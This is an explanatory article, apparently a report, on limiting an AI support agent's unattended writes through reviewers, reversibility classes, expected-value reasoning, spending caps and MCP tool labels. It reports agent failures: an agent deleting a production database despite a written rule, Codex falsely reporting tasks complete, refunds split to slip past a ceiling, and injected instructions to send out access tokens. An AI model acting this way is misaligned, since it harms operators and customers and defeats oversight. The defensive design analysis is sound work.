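Willison, writing the day after Anthropic published its results, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He worried in particular about malicious software packages with ordinary-looking instructions, and didn't see how any version of auto mode could stop them. He would rather find a practical way to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports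 that an attack from outside the commissioned test set succeeded later that month against Opus 5 in auto mode, in a small number of trials.

### Which writes these results cover

Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding agents. It supports using an automatic reviewer for shell commands, code repositories and transfers of data to unfamiliar places, at least where the alternative is no review or a tired person clicking "yes". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

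There is much less evidence about business systems. Trajectory's scenarios included financial fraud and tasks in a web browser, but they measured resistance to attackers, not ordinary mistakes with customers' money. None of the tests shows how often a reviewer would catch a refund on the wrong order, an apology to the wrong customer or a $200 gift card that nobody approved. When Anthropic announced in October that it was extending auto mode to most of its Claude apps, it said its published data was specifically for Claude Code.

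Some of auto mode's rules should carry over to the support agent. One blocks the agent from sending sensitive details to anyone the user hasn't authorised to receive them. That could stop it from emailing a customer's phone number to a stranger. The gift card would be harder to catch, because issuing one is a normal action and the default rules mostly concern code, infrastructure and data. The shop could add its refund and gift card policies in prose, but the published miss rates wouldn't apply to its own rules.

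Claude Code's reviewer treats the user as entitled to give instructions, which is reasonable when the user is a developer working on her own project. But when customers chat directly with the shop's support agent, the user is a stranger who may be asking for money. A message such as "refund order 123 in full" meets the reviewer's usual standard for permission because it names the action and the target, but only the shop can decide whether the customer is owed the refund.

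## Which writes should run unattended?

The shop has to decide, for each kind of write, whether its support agent may make it alone, must ask first or shouldn't make it at all. Having a person or an automatic reviewer check every write would take time and still miss some harmful ones, and a note on a ticket needs less care than an email to every customer.

### What makes one write riskier than another

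IMDA judges risk by how likely something is to go wrong and how bad the result would be. Its framework lists factors that raise one or both. IMDA wrote the list to assess a whole use of AI, such as customer support, but it also helps in comparing two writes by the same agent.

| IMDA's factor | What it raises | What it means for a single write |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: how much error the use can tolerate | Impact | A wrong refund costs money, while a clumsy internal note costs a moment's confusion |
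| Access to sensitive data | Impact | An email can carry a customer's phone number out of the shop; closing a ticket can't |
| Access to external systems | Both | A payment company acts on a wrong request at once, and text from outside may contain an attack |
| Scope of actions | Impact | A tool that tags tickets can do one small thing; control of a web browser can do almost anything |
| Reversibility | Impact | The shop can correct a record, but it may have to honour a sale |
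| Autonomy | Likelihood | An agent that follows a refund procedure has fewer ways to go wrong than one that decides what seems fair |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Copying an order number is easier than applying a nuanced returns policy |
| An outside provider | Likelihood | If a vendor runs the agent, the shop may not know why it chose a write |
| System complexity | Likelihood | An agent that issues refunds may act on a mistake by another agent that reads complaints |

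Autonomy, provider and system complexity mostly describe the agent, so they are much the same for every write it makes on a ticket, while impact varies far more. The history of the session matters too. IMDA warns that the risk grows if an agent's memory keeps sensitive data across sessions, since an email it sends on Friday could leak something it read on Monday.

IMDA doesn't weight the factors or combine them into a score, but it recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also recommends approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Read literally, that would require an employee to approve every apology and every $40 refund, which is hardly practical for a shop with thousands of tickets a day. The shop needs a more precise way to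 judge which actions it can reverse.

### Restoring a record and unsending an email

Software can often put back what it changed, but a real undo also removes the consequences. If the agent enters a wrong address in a customer's record, restoring the old one fixes the mistake as long as nobody has used the wrong address. If a courier has already left a replacement lamp on a stranger's doorstep, restoring the record doesn't bring the lamp back. Similarly, deleting an email from the server doesn't change the fact that someone has read it.

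Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone has recorded that state in full, whoever made the change can already write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. A log of the agent's actions might meet the first condition and still leave the shop unable to restore anything.

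They sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. The examples here are from the lamp shop.

| Class | Test | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act | Opening a ticket |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three conditions | Act, then notify | Changing a ticket's internal priority |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget | Placing an order that the supplier will cancel for a fixed fee |
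| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access also belong here | Ask each time | Refunding the wrong customer |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation | Emailing a customer's phone number to a stranger |

Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to an outsider in R4, so "Thanks, we've received your photo" is in the same class as the leaked phone number. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a similar scheme but call a sent email compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Each view is right about some emails, since a correction repairs most of the damage from a wrong delivery date but none from a leaked phone number. The shop should therefore classify its emails by content and recipient, because a single class for the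 email tool will be too strict for some messages or too lax for others.

A scheme can be hard to apply, even for the people who devised it. With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They marked 333 as having no effect and 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. His ratings matched the draft for 75 and were stricter for 67. An operator can't simply rely on the labels that come with a tool, either. MCP lets a tool's developer mark it as read-only or destructive, but has no label for an action that the operator could compensate for at a known cost. Classes derived from those labels differed from the draft for 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare.

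An undo can also destroy work that other people have done since the write, so an undo that is safe a minute after the write may be destructive a few days later. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit, but it had to leave the file alone when the agent and the colleague had changed the same line. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later.

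Undoing a write is even harder on systems that belong to someone else. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. It also describes a failure in which an agent restarts after a crash and repeats steps it had already completed. In the shop, an agent that did this might give the customer with the broken lamp her $40 twice.

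Zhai and colleagues point out that once an agent has made a write that nobody can exactly reverse, a better model can't remove the work and expense of making up for it. An operator can reduce these only by changing the tools or by leaving the irreversible step until last. Railway, for example, added a way to cancel after the PocketOS deletion. The loss to consider when deciding on approval is therefore whatever remains after the best available undo, including the fee, the apology and the staff time.

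### How Dayos sorts its IT tickets

IMDA's framework includes a worked case from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells an agent platform called Hero. Dayos used Hero to build an agent for its own internal IT requests, replacing ServiceNow, a commercial ticketing system. Before the launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

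| Tier | Share of tickets | Typical requests | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes an action, adjusts it until the user confirms, and closes the ticket with no engineer involved |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Reads logs, queries other systems and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
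| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

For Tier 1, a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of tickets biweekly, using the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence score. Dayos may allow some automation in Tier 3 once it has better safeguards, such as several agents checking each other's work.

Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The savings figure doesn't include the new agent's running costs, and Dayos would presumably have saved the same fees if an engineer had approved every ticket. Dayos gives no error rates for any tier, so the case is a useful example of how to sort writes but can't show whether Dayos sorted them correctly.

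Tier 1 also isn't quite unattended, since the person who raised the ticket confirms the action. She can tell whether the agent understood her request, but her confirmation doesn't establish that she should get what she asked for. An impostor trying to get into a colleague's account would confirm the password reset. Dayos calls these actions fully reversible, but while an engineer can reset the password again, he can't undo the disclosure of any emails the impostor has already read.

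The three questions cover how large the loss could be, how likely it is that the loss can be undone, and how practical review is. They don't cover how often the agent is likely to be wrong or how much the company gains when it is right. Two types of ticket with the same answers could therefore need different treatment if the agent handles one almost perfectly and gets the other wrong every week.

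### Comparing the three choices

Research on interfaces that share work between people and software has long weighed acting, asking and doing nothing by their expected value, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes. The same method works for a single kind of write. It needs five quantities:

- *b* is the expected benefit of the write, averaged over good and bad ones, with a harmful write bringing no benefit.
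- *p* is the chance that the write is harmful.
- *L* is the loss from a harmful write that remains after any undo.
- *r* is the share of harmful writes that a reviewer catches.
- *c* is the cost of one review, including the delay.

If the agent makes the write without asking, the shop gains *b* on average and suffers the loss *L* with probability *p*:

Run unattended: *b* − *pL*

If the agent asks first, the shop pays *c* for every review. The reviewer stops a share *r* of the harmful writes, so only 1 − *r* of the expected loss remains:

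Ask: *b* − *c* − (1 − *r*)*pL*

If the shop withholds the permission, nothing happens:

Withhold: 0

The formula for asking assumes that the reviewer never rejects a good write. If she rejects a share *f* of good writes, *b* shrinks to (1 − *f*)*b*.

The value of asking minus the value of running is *rpL* − *c*, so asking is better whenever the harm the reviewer prevents is worth more than her time. The benefit *b* cancels out, so a write's usefulness is not a reason to skip the review, unless the delay from review makes the write less useful. But *b* does matter in deciding whether to allow the write at all.

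The comparison applies only to writes the agent has authority to make. *Proactive Service Agents* rules out any outside action when it is unclear whether the user has authorised it, however high its expected value. The agent may still ask for permission.

### A ticket comment and a mass email

Suppose the support agent can add ticket comments that only the shop's staff can see, and can send a promotional email to every customer. The amounts below are invented, but the 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, used here as an example of weak review.

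| | Ticket comment | Mass email |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, *b* | $2 | $100 |
| Chance of harm, *p* | 1% | 0.5% |
| Remaining loss, *L* | $10 | $50,000 |
| Cost of review, *c* | $0.50 | $1 |
| **Run unattended** | **$1.90** | **−$150** |
| **Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6%** | **$1.41** | **−$117** |
| **Ask a reviewer who catches 90%** | **$1.49** | **$74** |
| **Withhold** | **$0** | **$0** |

For the comment, the expected loss is 1% of $10, or ten cents. Even a perfect reviewer would cost fifty cents to prevent ten cents of harm, so the agent should write its comments without review. A perfect reviewer would be worth paying for only if the agent got more than 5% of its comments wrong.

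For the email, the expected loss is 0.5% of $50,000, or $250, which is more than the $100 benefit. The weak reviewer costs $1 and removes only $34 of that loss, so asking her is better than letting the agent send the email alone. But the shop still loses $117 on average each time, so it would do better not to let the agent send mass emails at all.

When reviewers miss too many harmful writes, withholding permission can be better than asking for approval, because the shop goes ahead with a dangerous write in the belief that someone is checking it. With these figures, asking is worth more than withholding only if the reviewer catches more than about 60% of harmful emails. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people were below that rate with the plainest screen and above it with the best one. If the same held for the shop's emails, whether the agent should have the permission would depend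 on the design of the screen.

The shop can also pay for a more careful review. If catching 90% of harmful emails took an employee half an hour and cost $20, the email would still be worth $55. Even good reviewers sometimes refuse harmless requests. If a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful emails for $1 also refuses 14% of good ones, as Hossain's participants did with the best screen, the email is worth $60 instead of $74.

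If the shop withholds permission, an employee can still write the email to customers herself, so *b* should count only what the agent adds beyond her own work. If the agent only saves her $30 of time, the case for letting it send the email unattended is weaker still.

For writes that the shop can fully redo, most of *L* is the time it takes to find and repair a mistake, which grows if the agent builds further steps on the mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025) models when an agent should ask for confirmation during a long task to minimise the user's total time. In a test of the model with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, confirming at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Minimising time is the wrong goal for a mass email, though, because nobody can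 redo that step.

### One tool, different answers

Two calls to the same tool can deserve different treatment. For example, a $40 refund is routine if the customer's lamp is broken, but not if the customer never placed the order. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to sort each proposed action into execute, ask or refuse. They collected actions from agents working in nine kinds of business software, including ticketing, email and medical records systems. Some tasks came with a short profile of the user, so the same action might go ahead for someone who had approved routine work in advance but need confirmation for someone more cautious.

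In tests by Chen and colleagues, the strongest general-purpose models chose correctly only about 70 to 73% of the time without training for the task. There was often a trade-off between asking needlessly and failing to ask. DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly on just 3.7% of the actions that should have gone ahead, but executed more than 57% of those it should have asked about. Chen and colleagues report that their own model kept both errors low, and an operator can adjust a threshold to make it ask more or less often.

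An accuracy score still counts a needless question about a ticket comment the same as a disastrous mass email, though in the shop's example the email costs about 100,000 times as much. A model of this kind could help sort individual calls, but the shop would have to set the threshold based on how much a mistake with each tool could cost.

### When nobody knows the chance of harm

The weakness of the comparison is that it depends on *p*. The shop can estimate *p* for writes that an agent makes often by checking a sample of them, but a new task has no past writes to check.

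Using a single best guess for *p* can mislead. Suppose the shop believes that 0.1% of its mass emails would be harmful, which makes running unattended worth $50 per email. It also thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 5%. The weighted average of the two is 0.59%, and at that rate running unattended loses an expected $195 per email. Most of that loss comes from the 5% case, which the shop considers unlikely.

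It is safer to ask which values of *p* would change the decision. Running the mass email unattended is better than asking a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful emails only if fewer than one email in 45,000 is harmful. A shop that sends one a week would need more than 860 years to send that many, so it will never have the evidence to show that its rate is that low. Asking that reviewer is better than withholding until *p* reaches about 2%. If the shop's best guess is 0.5%, asking is the right choice unless the true figure is about four times higher or more than 200 times lower. If the decision changes within the range of plausible guesses, the shop should start with the more cautious choice.

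### Rare disasters and other people's losses

Averages can also hide rare disasters. Suppose each unattended update to a customer record saves a shop $1, but one in 100,000 wipes the customer database and costs the shop $1 million. The expected loss is $10 per update, ten times the saving. Yet if the shop makes a thousand updates a day, it has about a 74% chance of getting through the first month without a disaster. It would then report a saving of $30,000 and might well extend the permission to other agents. Anthropic found that high-risk actions are a small share of agents' actions, but it similarly warns that a single error can still be significant.

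An expected value also treats a small, certain loss and a tiny chance of bankruptcy as interchangeable. A large retailer might reasonably risk losing $1 million if the average outcome were a gain. The same loss would bankrupt a lamp shop with $200,000 in the bank, and no number of $1 savings afterwards could make up for it.

The result also depends on whose losses are included in *L*. Suppose a harmful mass email exposes customers' addresses. The shop loses $10,000 in business and staff time, and its customers bear the other $40,000. If the shop counts only its own losses, running the email unattended appears to be worth $50. If it counts everyone's, the value falls to −$150. Somebody has to decide whether to include customers' losses before doing the calculation, though in some cases the law will already have settled this.

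Some of these losses are hard to price, such as a customer's former partner learning her new address. *Proactive Service Agents* suggests that designers either fix the weights for different kinds of loss in advance or report the losses separately, with limits on each. The shop could take the second approach and rule that no unattended write may send one customer's details to another, however large the benefit. That seems better than inventing a dollar value for a customer's safety, which the benefit of a large enough promotion could then outweigh.

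### Harmless writes that add up to harm

Writes that are permitted individually can add up to a result that nobody would have permitted. If the shop requires approval for refunds above $100, an agent could still return $400 through ten refunds of $40. It might do this without trying to evade the rule, perhaps because the tool rejected the full amount but accepted smaller ones.

An earlier write can change the effect of a later one. Suppose a shop's agent may update a customer's address and send replacements to the address on file. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, but together they let a stranger who claims to be the customer change the address and then have a replacement lamp sent to himself. If the shop estimated *p* for replacements when only its staff changed addresses, that estimate is too low once the agent can change them too. The shop should work out the comparison for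 the two writes together.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes the general problem. Even without an attacker, a system that authorises calls one at a time can allow a sequence that adds up to more permission than any of its rules was meant to grant.

Hossain and colleagues distinguish violations that are visible in a single call, such as a payment to a banned recipient, from cumulative ones, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the call to earlier steps. They built a monitor that records where the contents of each file came from and compares the combined effect of the agent's steps with the user's original instruction. In 240 simulated attacks on two small models, the agents carried out forbidden actions 110 times without the monitor and 13 times with it. They completed 214 of 240 harmless tasks without the monitor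 and 206 with it.

Most of the monitor's success came from its record of earlier steps. In a separate test, it caught 86% of cumulative violations with the full record, 64% when the researchers withheld part of it, and only 20% without it. This is a concern because outside systems may give the shop little information about what happened after a write. The tests also used scripted attacks, so the rates could be quite different in a real business.

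Waghmare and Sufi tested a cruder rule that needs less information. Once an agent has read any data, it must ask before making a call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to recordings of earlier agent runs. It would have required approval in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 under a rule that asked only about writes. It caught the other 11 only because it counted loading a web page as a way to send data out. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the number of prompts rose only from 1,895 to 1,904. The recordings can't show whether a person would have refused the attacks.

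The shop's support agent would trigger that rule constantly, because on almost every ticket it reads a customer's record and then emails the customer, whose address won't be on a fixed list of approved destinations. An employee would soon be approving hundreds of emails a day and reading them less carefully. A rule that checked whether the recipient was the customer on the ticket would interrupt the employee far less often, but it would still miss an email to the right person that contained someone else's phone number.

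## How should the permission be limited?

An operator can let an agent write unattended and still decide in advance what it may change, for whom, how much and until when. IMDA recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. The shop could apply this principle to its support agent with seven limits.

| Limit | The shop's version | Failure it contains |
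|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools and operations | The agent can comment, reply and refund, but can't issue gift cards or delete anything | It settles a complaint with a $200 gift card that nobody approved |
| Permitted destinations | Emails go only to the customer on the ticket, refunds only to the card that paid | A hijacked agent sends data or money to a stranger |
| Bounds on inputs | Refunds above $50 need approval | A misplaced decimal point turns $40 into $4,000 |
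| Caps on rate and total | 20 refunds an hour, $500 a day | The agent misreads the refund policy and repeats the mistake all night |
| Expiry | The permission lapses after 30 days | A permission meant for the holiday rush still works in June |
| Separate identity | The agent has its own account | A refund appears under the name of an employee who was asleep |
| Narrow credentials | The agent's key works only for its own tasks | A token made for web domains deletes a database, as at PocketOS |

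### Tools and destinations

A list of permitted tools works only if the agent has no other way to do what the list rules out. If the support agent could run shell commands, it could send its own request to the payment company with any key it found, so the shop should leave the shell off the list.

A tool's name may not be enough to identify it. According to *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, names are unique only within one server, so two connected servers could each offer a tool called "refund". A server can also change its list of tools. The shop's rules should name both the server and the tool, and deny any tool that nobody at the shop has reviewed.

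Rules that match the text of a command are especially easy to get wrong. Docker gives the example of a "Safe Shell Agent" that may run any command starting with `find` but none starting with `rm`, the usual command for deleting files. However, `find` has a `-delete` option that removes every file it finds, so the agent could empty a folder without asking. It is much easier to limit a tool that does only one thing.

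The shop can prevent the agent from choosing who receives an email. The agent supplies a ticket number and a message, and the shop's software looks up the customer's address. A stranger who hijacks the agent then can't redirect the email, and the agent can't mistype the address. The same approach works for refunds if the software always returns money to the card used for the purchase.

A message to the right customer could still contain someone else's phone number. Limiting what the agent can read helps, because it can't leak a number it hasn't read. If the software gives it only the record of the customer on the current ticket, and clears its memory between tickets, it has little else to disclose. IMDA describes a similar precaution at Stability Solutions, a company that builds blockchain infrastructure. The company's public-facing agent works from a selected set of data, while its internal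 agents can access much more of the company's information.

### Amounts, totals and expiry dates

If the $50 ceiling applies to each refund separately, an agent can still issue a large refund by splitting it into small ones. The shop can prevent this by applying the ceiling to the total refunded on each order. After one $40 refund, a second $40 refund would bring the total to $80 and need approval.

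A daily cap limits the damage from mistakes that look reasonable one at a time. If the agent wrongly refunds $40 on each of 1,000 tickets overnight, the shop loses $40,000. With a cap of $500 a day, it loses at most $500 before the agent has to ask. But the cap also makes genuine customers wait for refunds on a day when a whole shipment arrives broken, and an attacker could use up the allowance to delay everyone else's refunds.

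The software must count a refund toward the daily limit before sending it. Suppose the limit is $500, the agent has refunded $460 today, and two copies of it each try to refund another $40. If the software checks both requests at the same moment, each appears to fit within the limit, and the day's total reaches $540. To prevent this, the software should reserve the first $40 before it checks the second request. It should release the reservation only if the payment company confirms that the refund failed.

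Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to calculate salaries, check expense claims and pay staff each month. Before each payroll, the human resources director issues a new digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the government contribution rates and the limits on expense claims. The credential also caps the combined bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin.

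Software running in a protected area of the hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any action the credential doesn't allow. Salaries and bank details stay in that area, so the agent receives only employee reference codes and the reasons for any flags.

Suppose base salaries come to $200,000 and the director adds a 5% margin. If the agent tries to pay everyone twice, the $400,000 transfer exceeds the $210,000 ceiling and fails. But if it overpays one employee by $8,000, the total could still fall below the ceiling, so another check would have to catch the mistake. Setting the ceiling every month keeps it tight, whereas a yearly ceiling would need room for the month with the largest bonuses. IMDA's account describes a careful design, but it doesn't include error rates or a count of blocked payments that would show how well the design works.

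The credential also expires at the end of the cycle, so a forgotten permission doesn't stay active. IMDA recommends that an agent's authority normally last for a limited time or a single session, and that the agent be unable to pass it on. For the shop, 30 days is probably short enough that somebody will remember why the agent has the permission when it comes up for renewal.

### A separate account and a narrow key

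If the agent works through an employee's account, the shop can't easily tell its refunds from hers or shut it off without locking her out. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department responsible for it. The operator should also keep a central list of agents so it can remove those it no longer needs.

A separate account can create a problem if the agent has more authority than the person instructing it. For example, a trainee who may refund only $20 could get around her limit by asking an agent that may refund $50 to issue the refund. Under IMDA's rule, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have, so the software should apply the lower of the two limits. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems handle this poorly, since they usually assume one individual with fixed permissions.

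Credentials have a similar weakness. A payment company may offer a key that works only for refunds but have no way to limit each refund to $50. The shop can then keep the key in a small refund program. The agent sends a request to the program, which checks the order, the $50 limit and the daily total before contacting the payment company. Because the agent never has the key, it can't bypass those checks.

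Relying only on rules in the agent's own software is less safe than also enforcing limits outside it. Docker warns that its permission rules run on the user's side and aren't a security boundary for an untrusted agent. The rules also match text patterns and don't compare numbers, so they are poorly suited to capping refunds.

An operator can also place a gateway between its agents and their tools. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project announced that requests sent over HTTP must now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block a tool by name without reading the rest of the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool's developer can also have some inputs copied into headers. These can include whole numbers but not decimals, so a gateway could check the amount of a refund if it is expressed in cents.

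### How does software know that a call is a write?

None of these limits helps much if the software treats a write as a read. The safest approach is for the operator to classify each tool itself, but a company with hundreds of tools may be tempted to use the labels that come with them. The Model Context Protocol standard has four such labels, all of them optional (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Label | What it answers | If the label is missing | How the agent's software might use it |
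|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | Assume no | Skip the approval prompt |
| Destructive | Does it remove or overwrite something, as opposed to only adding? | Assume yes | Show a warning |
| Idempotent (repeatable) | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | Assume no | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | Does it deal with an open-ended range of outside parties? | Assume yes | Treat the results as possibly hostile |

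The defaults are cautious, but many servers come without labels and some agent software ignores the defaults. The labels are also only hints, and the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification requires agent software to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That version was still current in November 2026, with the next scheduled for 30 March 2027.

The requirement exists because a server's developer writes the labels for its tools. A malicious developer could label a tool as read-only and have it delete files. Operators use the labels mainly to decide whether to skip a check, so the developers with the most to gain from a false label are the ones an operator most needs to check. *Class ToolAnnotations*, in Model Context Protocol's C# library reference, advises against basing any decision about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server.

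An operator can still use an untrusted label to add a check. If an unfamiliar server labels a tool as destructive, there is little harm in believing it and asking for approval. The operator should ignore an untrusted label only if it would remove a check.

Even an accurate label can mislead. The destructive label distinguishes removing things from adding them, and sending an email only adds a message. A developer could therefore reasonably label a mass-email tool as non-destructive, although nobody can recall the emails. Software that asked for approval only before "destructive" calls would then run the shop's most dangerous write without approval.

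A single label also can't describe a tool whose effect depends on its input. A database tool might look up one customer or delete all of them, depending on the command. The project's working group lists labels that change between calls as an open question. Until it settles this, an operator can give the agent separate tools for looking up and changing records, with a read-only credential for the lookup tool. The database will then refuse any deletion sent through the lookup tool, even if the tool's label is wrong.

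### Ways to make a bad write less costly

Limits reduce the number and size of bad writes, but some will still get through. The shop can reduce the loss from those by giving itself a chance to cancel writes or by making sure each one happens only once.

The simplest limit is to have the agent prepare a draft for an employee to send. Gmail lets software create a draft and send it in a separate step, and GitHub has draft pull requests that nobody can merge until someone marks them as ready. But the operator should check what the agent's credential allows, because Gmail's usual permission for managing drafts also covers sending them. Drafts also save less time than unattended writes, because an employee has to review them.

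A delay takes less work, because the write goes ahead unless someone stops it. The shop could hold every reply for ten minutes before sending it. An employee is unlikely to read them all, but software could detect that the agent had prepared 300 nearly identical apologies and hold the whole batch. A delay would achieve very little if nothing were checked before it ended. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing a deletion works better, because customers are likely to notice when their data disappears.

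Some tools can preview their effects. Terraform, the program involved in Grigorev's loss, can list the resources it would create or delete before it changes anything. It can also save that plan and carry it out later, so the reviewer knows that what she approved is what will run. MCP lets a tool ask the user a question partway through a call, and the July specification removed the need to hold a connection open for the answer. Supabase, a database company, said in the project's announcement that this change would make it practical for its tools to ask users to approve the cost of a new project or the running of a query that would delete data. When no user is present, the operator needs a rule for answering the question.

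### Stopping a second refund

Retries need a different safeguard. If the connection fails before the payment company confirms a refund, the agent can't tell whether the refund went through, and trying again might pay the customer twice.

Many payment services prevent duplicate refunds with an idempotency key, a unique code that the software attaches to each refund request. If the service receives the same code again, it returns the result of the first request without issuing another refund. Stripe, a large payment company, has supported such keys for years.

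The shop's software should create the key from the ticket and the item, and reuse it for every attempt at the refund. If the agent creates a new key each time it restarts, the service will treat each attempt as a new refund. But a key based only on the order number would be too broad, because if two lamps in one order arrived broken, the service might treat the second refund as a repeat of the first.

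Before the shop grants the permission, it should work out a compensating action for any bad write that goes through, such as cancelling a purchase order or sending a corrected delivery date. The correction is also a write, so the same agent could get it wrong too. An employee should probably handle corrections herself unless they are as simple as cancelling an unshipped order.

### Written instructions or enforced limits?

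A written instruction such as "Never refund more than $50" limits the agent only if the model notices it, interprets it correctly and follows it. PocketOS had a written rule against destructive commands, and its agent deleted the database anyway. Still, writing an instruction is much easier than building a control. Instructions take minutes to change, and they can cover situations that nobody has built a control for.

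*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) tried to measure the difference by testing a 278-word file of rules for coding agents. Markdown is the plain-text format that developers commonly use for such files. Dhuri turned off the approval prompts in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model), then gave the agents coding tasks with no rules file, with the rules file, or with a neutral file of about the same length.

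Three of the agents also faced four temptations, each in five small projects: to use a forbidden route after the permitted one failed, to call a destructive administrative function, to obey a planted instruction to send out an access token, and to install a made-up software package. For the first three, Dhuri built a gate, a simple filter with no AI model, that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service.

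| File | Gate | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 45 | 3 | The gate blocked every request |
| Rules | Yes | 45 | 2 | The gate blocked every request |
| Neutral | No | 45 | 7 | The requests reached the simulated service, which itself refused them in 3 runs |
| None or rules | No | 0 | – | Dhuri's script left these runs out by mistake |

The missing runs would have shown whether the rules file alone stops an agent. With the gate in place, the difference between three attempts and two is far too small to support a conclusion. Dhuri had also decided in advance that a verdict needed at least 20 runs per group, but each temptation had only 15, so all four hypotheses about these temptations ended without a verdict.

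Only one of the nine hypotheses had any support. It was about cost, and the support was only for Claude Code. Three others were inconclusive, and one went untested because it depended on another succeeding. Dhuri wanted to test whether the rules reduced bugs, but he found no real bugs of the kinds he was checking for, with or without the file.

The rules file seems to have influenced the agents. OpenCode used an access token it had found in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, no found token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt. Five runs are too few to rely on, but written rules probably make a difference sometimes.

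The clearest effect of the rules file was to lower Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 percentage points. One rule was to require an idempotency key for any request that might be repeated, and another was to do exactly what each task specified. Codex required a key even where the task hadn't mentioned one. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, it reported that the task was complete when it had failed more than half of the hidden tests.

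The title claims more than the experiment can support, since a filter that rejects every forbidden request will block all of them by definition. But the Codex result is a good reason not to rely on written rules alone. One agent responded to the same sentence differently from the other three, and the shop could see a similar change if its supplier updated the model. A $50 ceiling in the refund program would apply whichever model requested the refund.

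The shop should still tell the agent about the ceiling so that it can explain to a customer that an employee will review her $400 refund. Otherwise, the agent may promise her the money before the review.

### Risks that a fixed rule can't describe

Dhuri's gate worked because he could list every forbidden request in advance. The shop can't list everything its agent shouldn't write to a customer. A program can search a reply for phone numbers that don't belong to the customer, but it won't recognise "your neighbour with the blue door ordered the same lamp" as a leak. It will also miss a sarcastic apology or a vague promise of compensation.

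IMDA generally prefers fixed rules, especially for high-risk actions, but says checks by a model can work best when a risk is hard to define. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore compliance company, uses both for an agent that answers security questionnaires using a client's documents. A model judges whether the evidence supports each answer, which would be hard to write as a rule. When the agent kept relying on expired documents, the company added expiry dates and versions to its records so that software could exclude those documents. If an answer still fails the quality checks after three attempts, the software stops the run.

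A model could check the shop's replies in the same way, as long as it could only make the policy stricter. It could send a reply to an employee for approval, but it couldn't raise the refund ceiling or add a recipient. If someone tricked the model, the fixed limits would still apply. If it wrongly flagged 2% of a thousand daily replies, an employee would have 20 extra replies to check each day. People took 33 seconds per check with the best approval screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. At that speed, the extra replies would take the employee 11 minutes.

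### A policy for the support agent

The following policy combines these limits. The amounts are only examples, and the shop's own software would enforce them outside the model.

```
SUPPORT AGENT POLICY
Account:  support-agent (the head of support answers for it)
Valid:    1 to 30 January 2027

Check the rules in this order. The first match decides.

1. DENY if
   - the policy is out of date
   - the software can't read the policy, ticket or totals
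   - this policy doesn't name the tool
   - an email would go to anyone but the ticket's customer
   - the order doesn't belong to that customer
   - a refund wouldn't go to the original payment method
   - refunds on the order would exceed the price paid
   - a refund is above $500

2. ASK an employee if
   - refunds on the order would total more than $50
   - today's unattended refunds would exceed $500
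   - the agent has issued 20 refunds in the past hour
   - the customer's contact details changed in the past
     7 days and the call is a refund or an email
   - the agent wants to change a delivery address
   - the content checker flags a reply or doesn't respond

3. ALLOW
   - reading the ticket and that customer's record
   - adding a comment that only staff can see
   - refunding a damaged item within 30 days of delivery,
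     with one retry key per item
   - replying to the customer after a 10-minute hold

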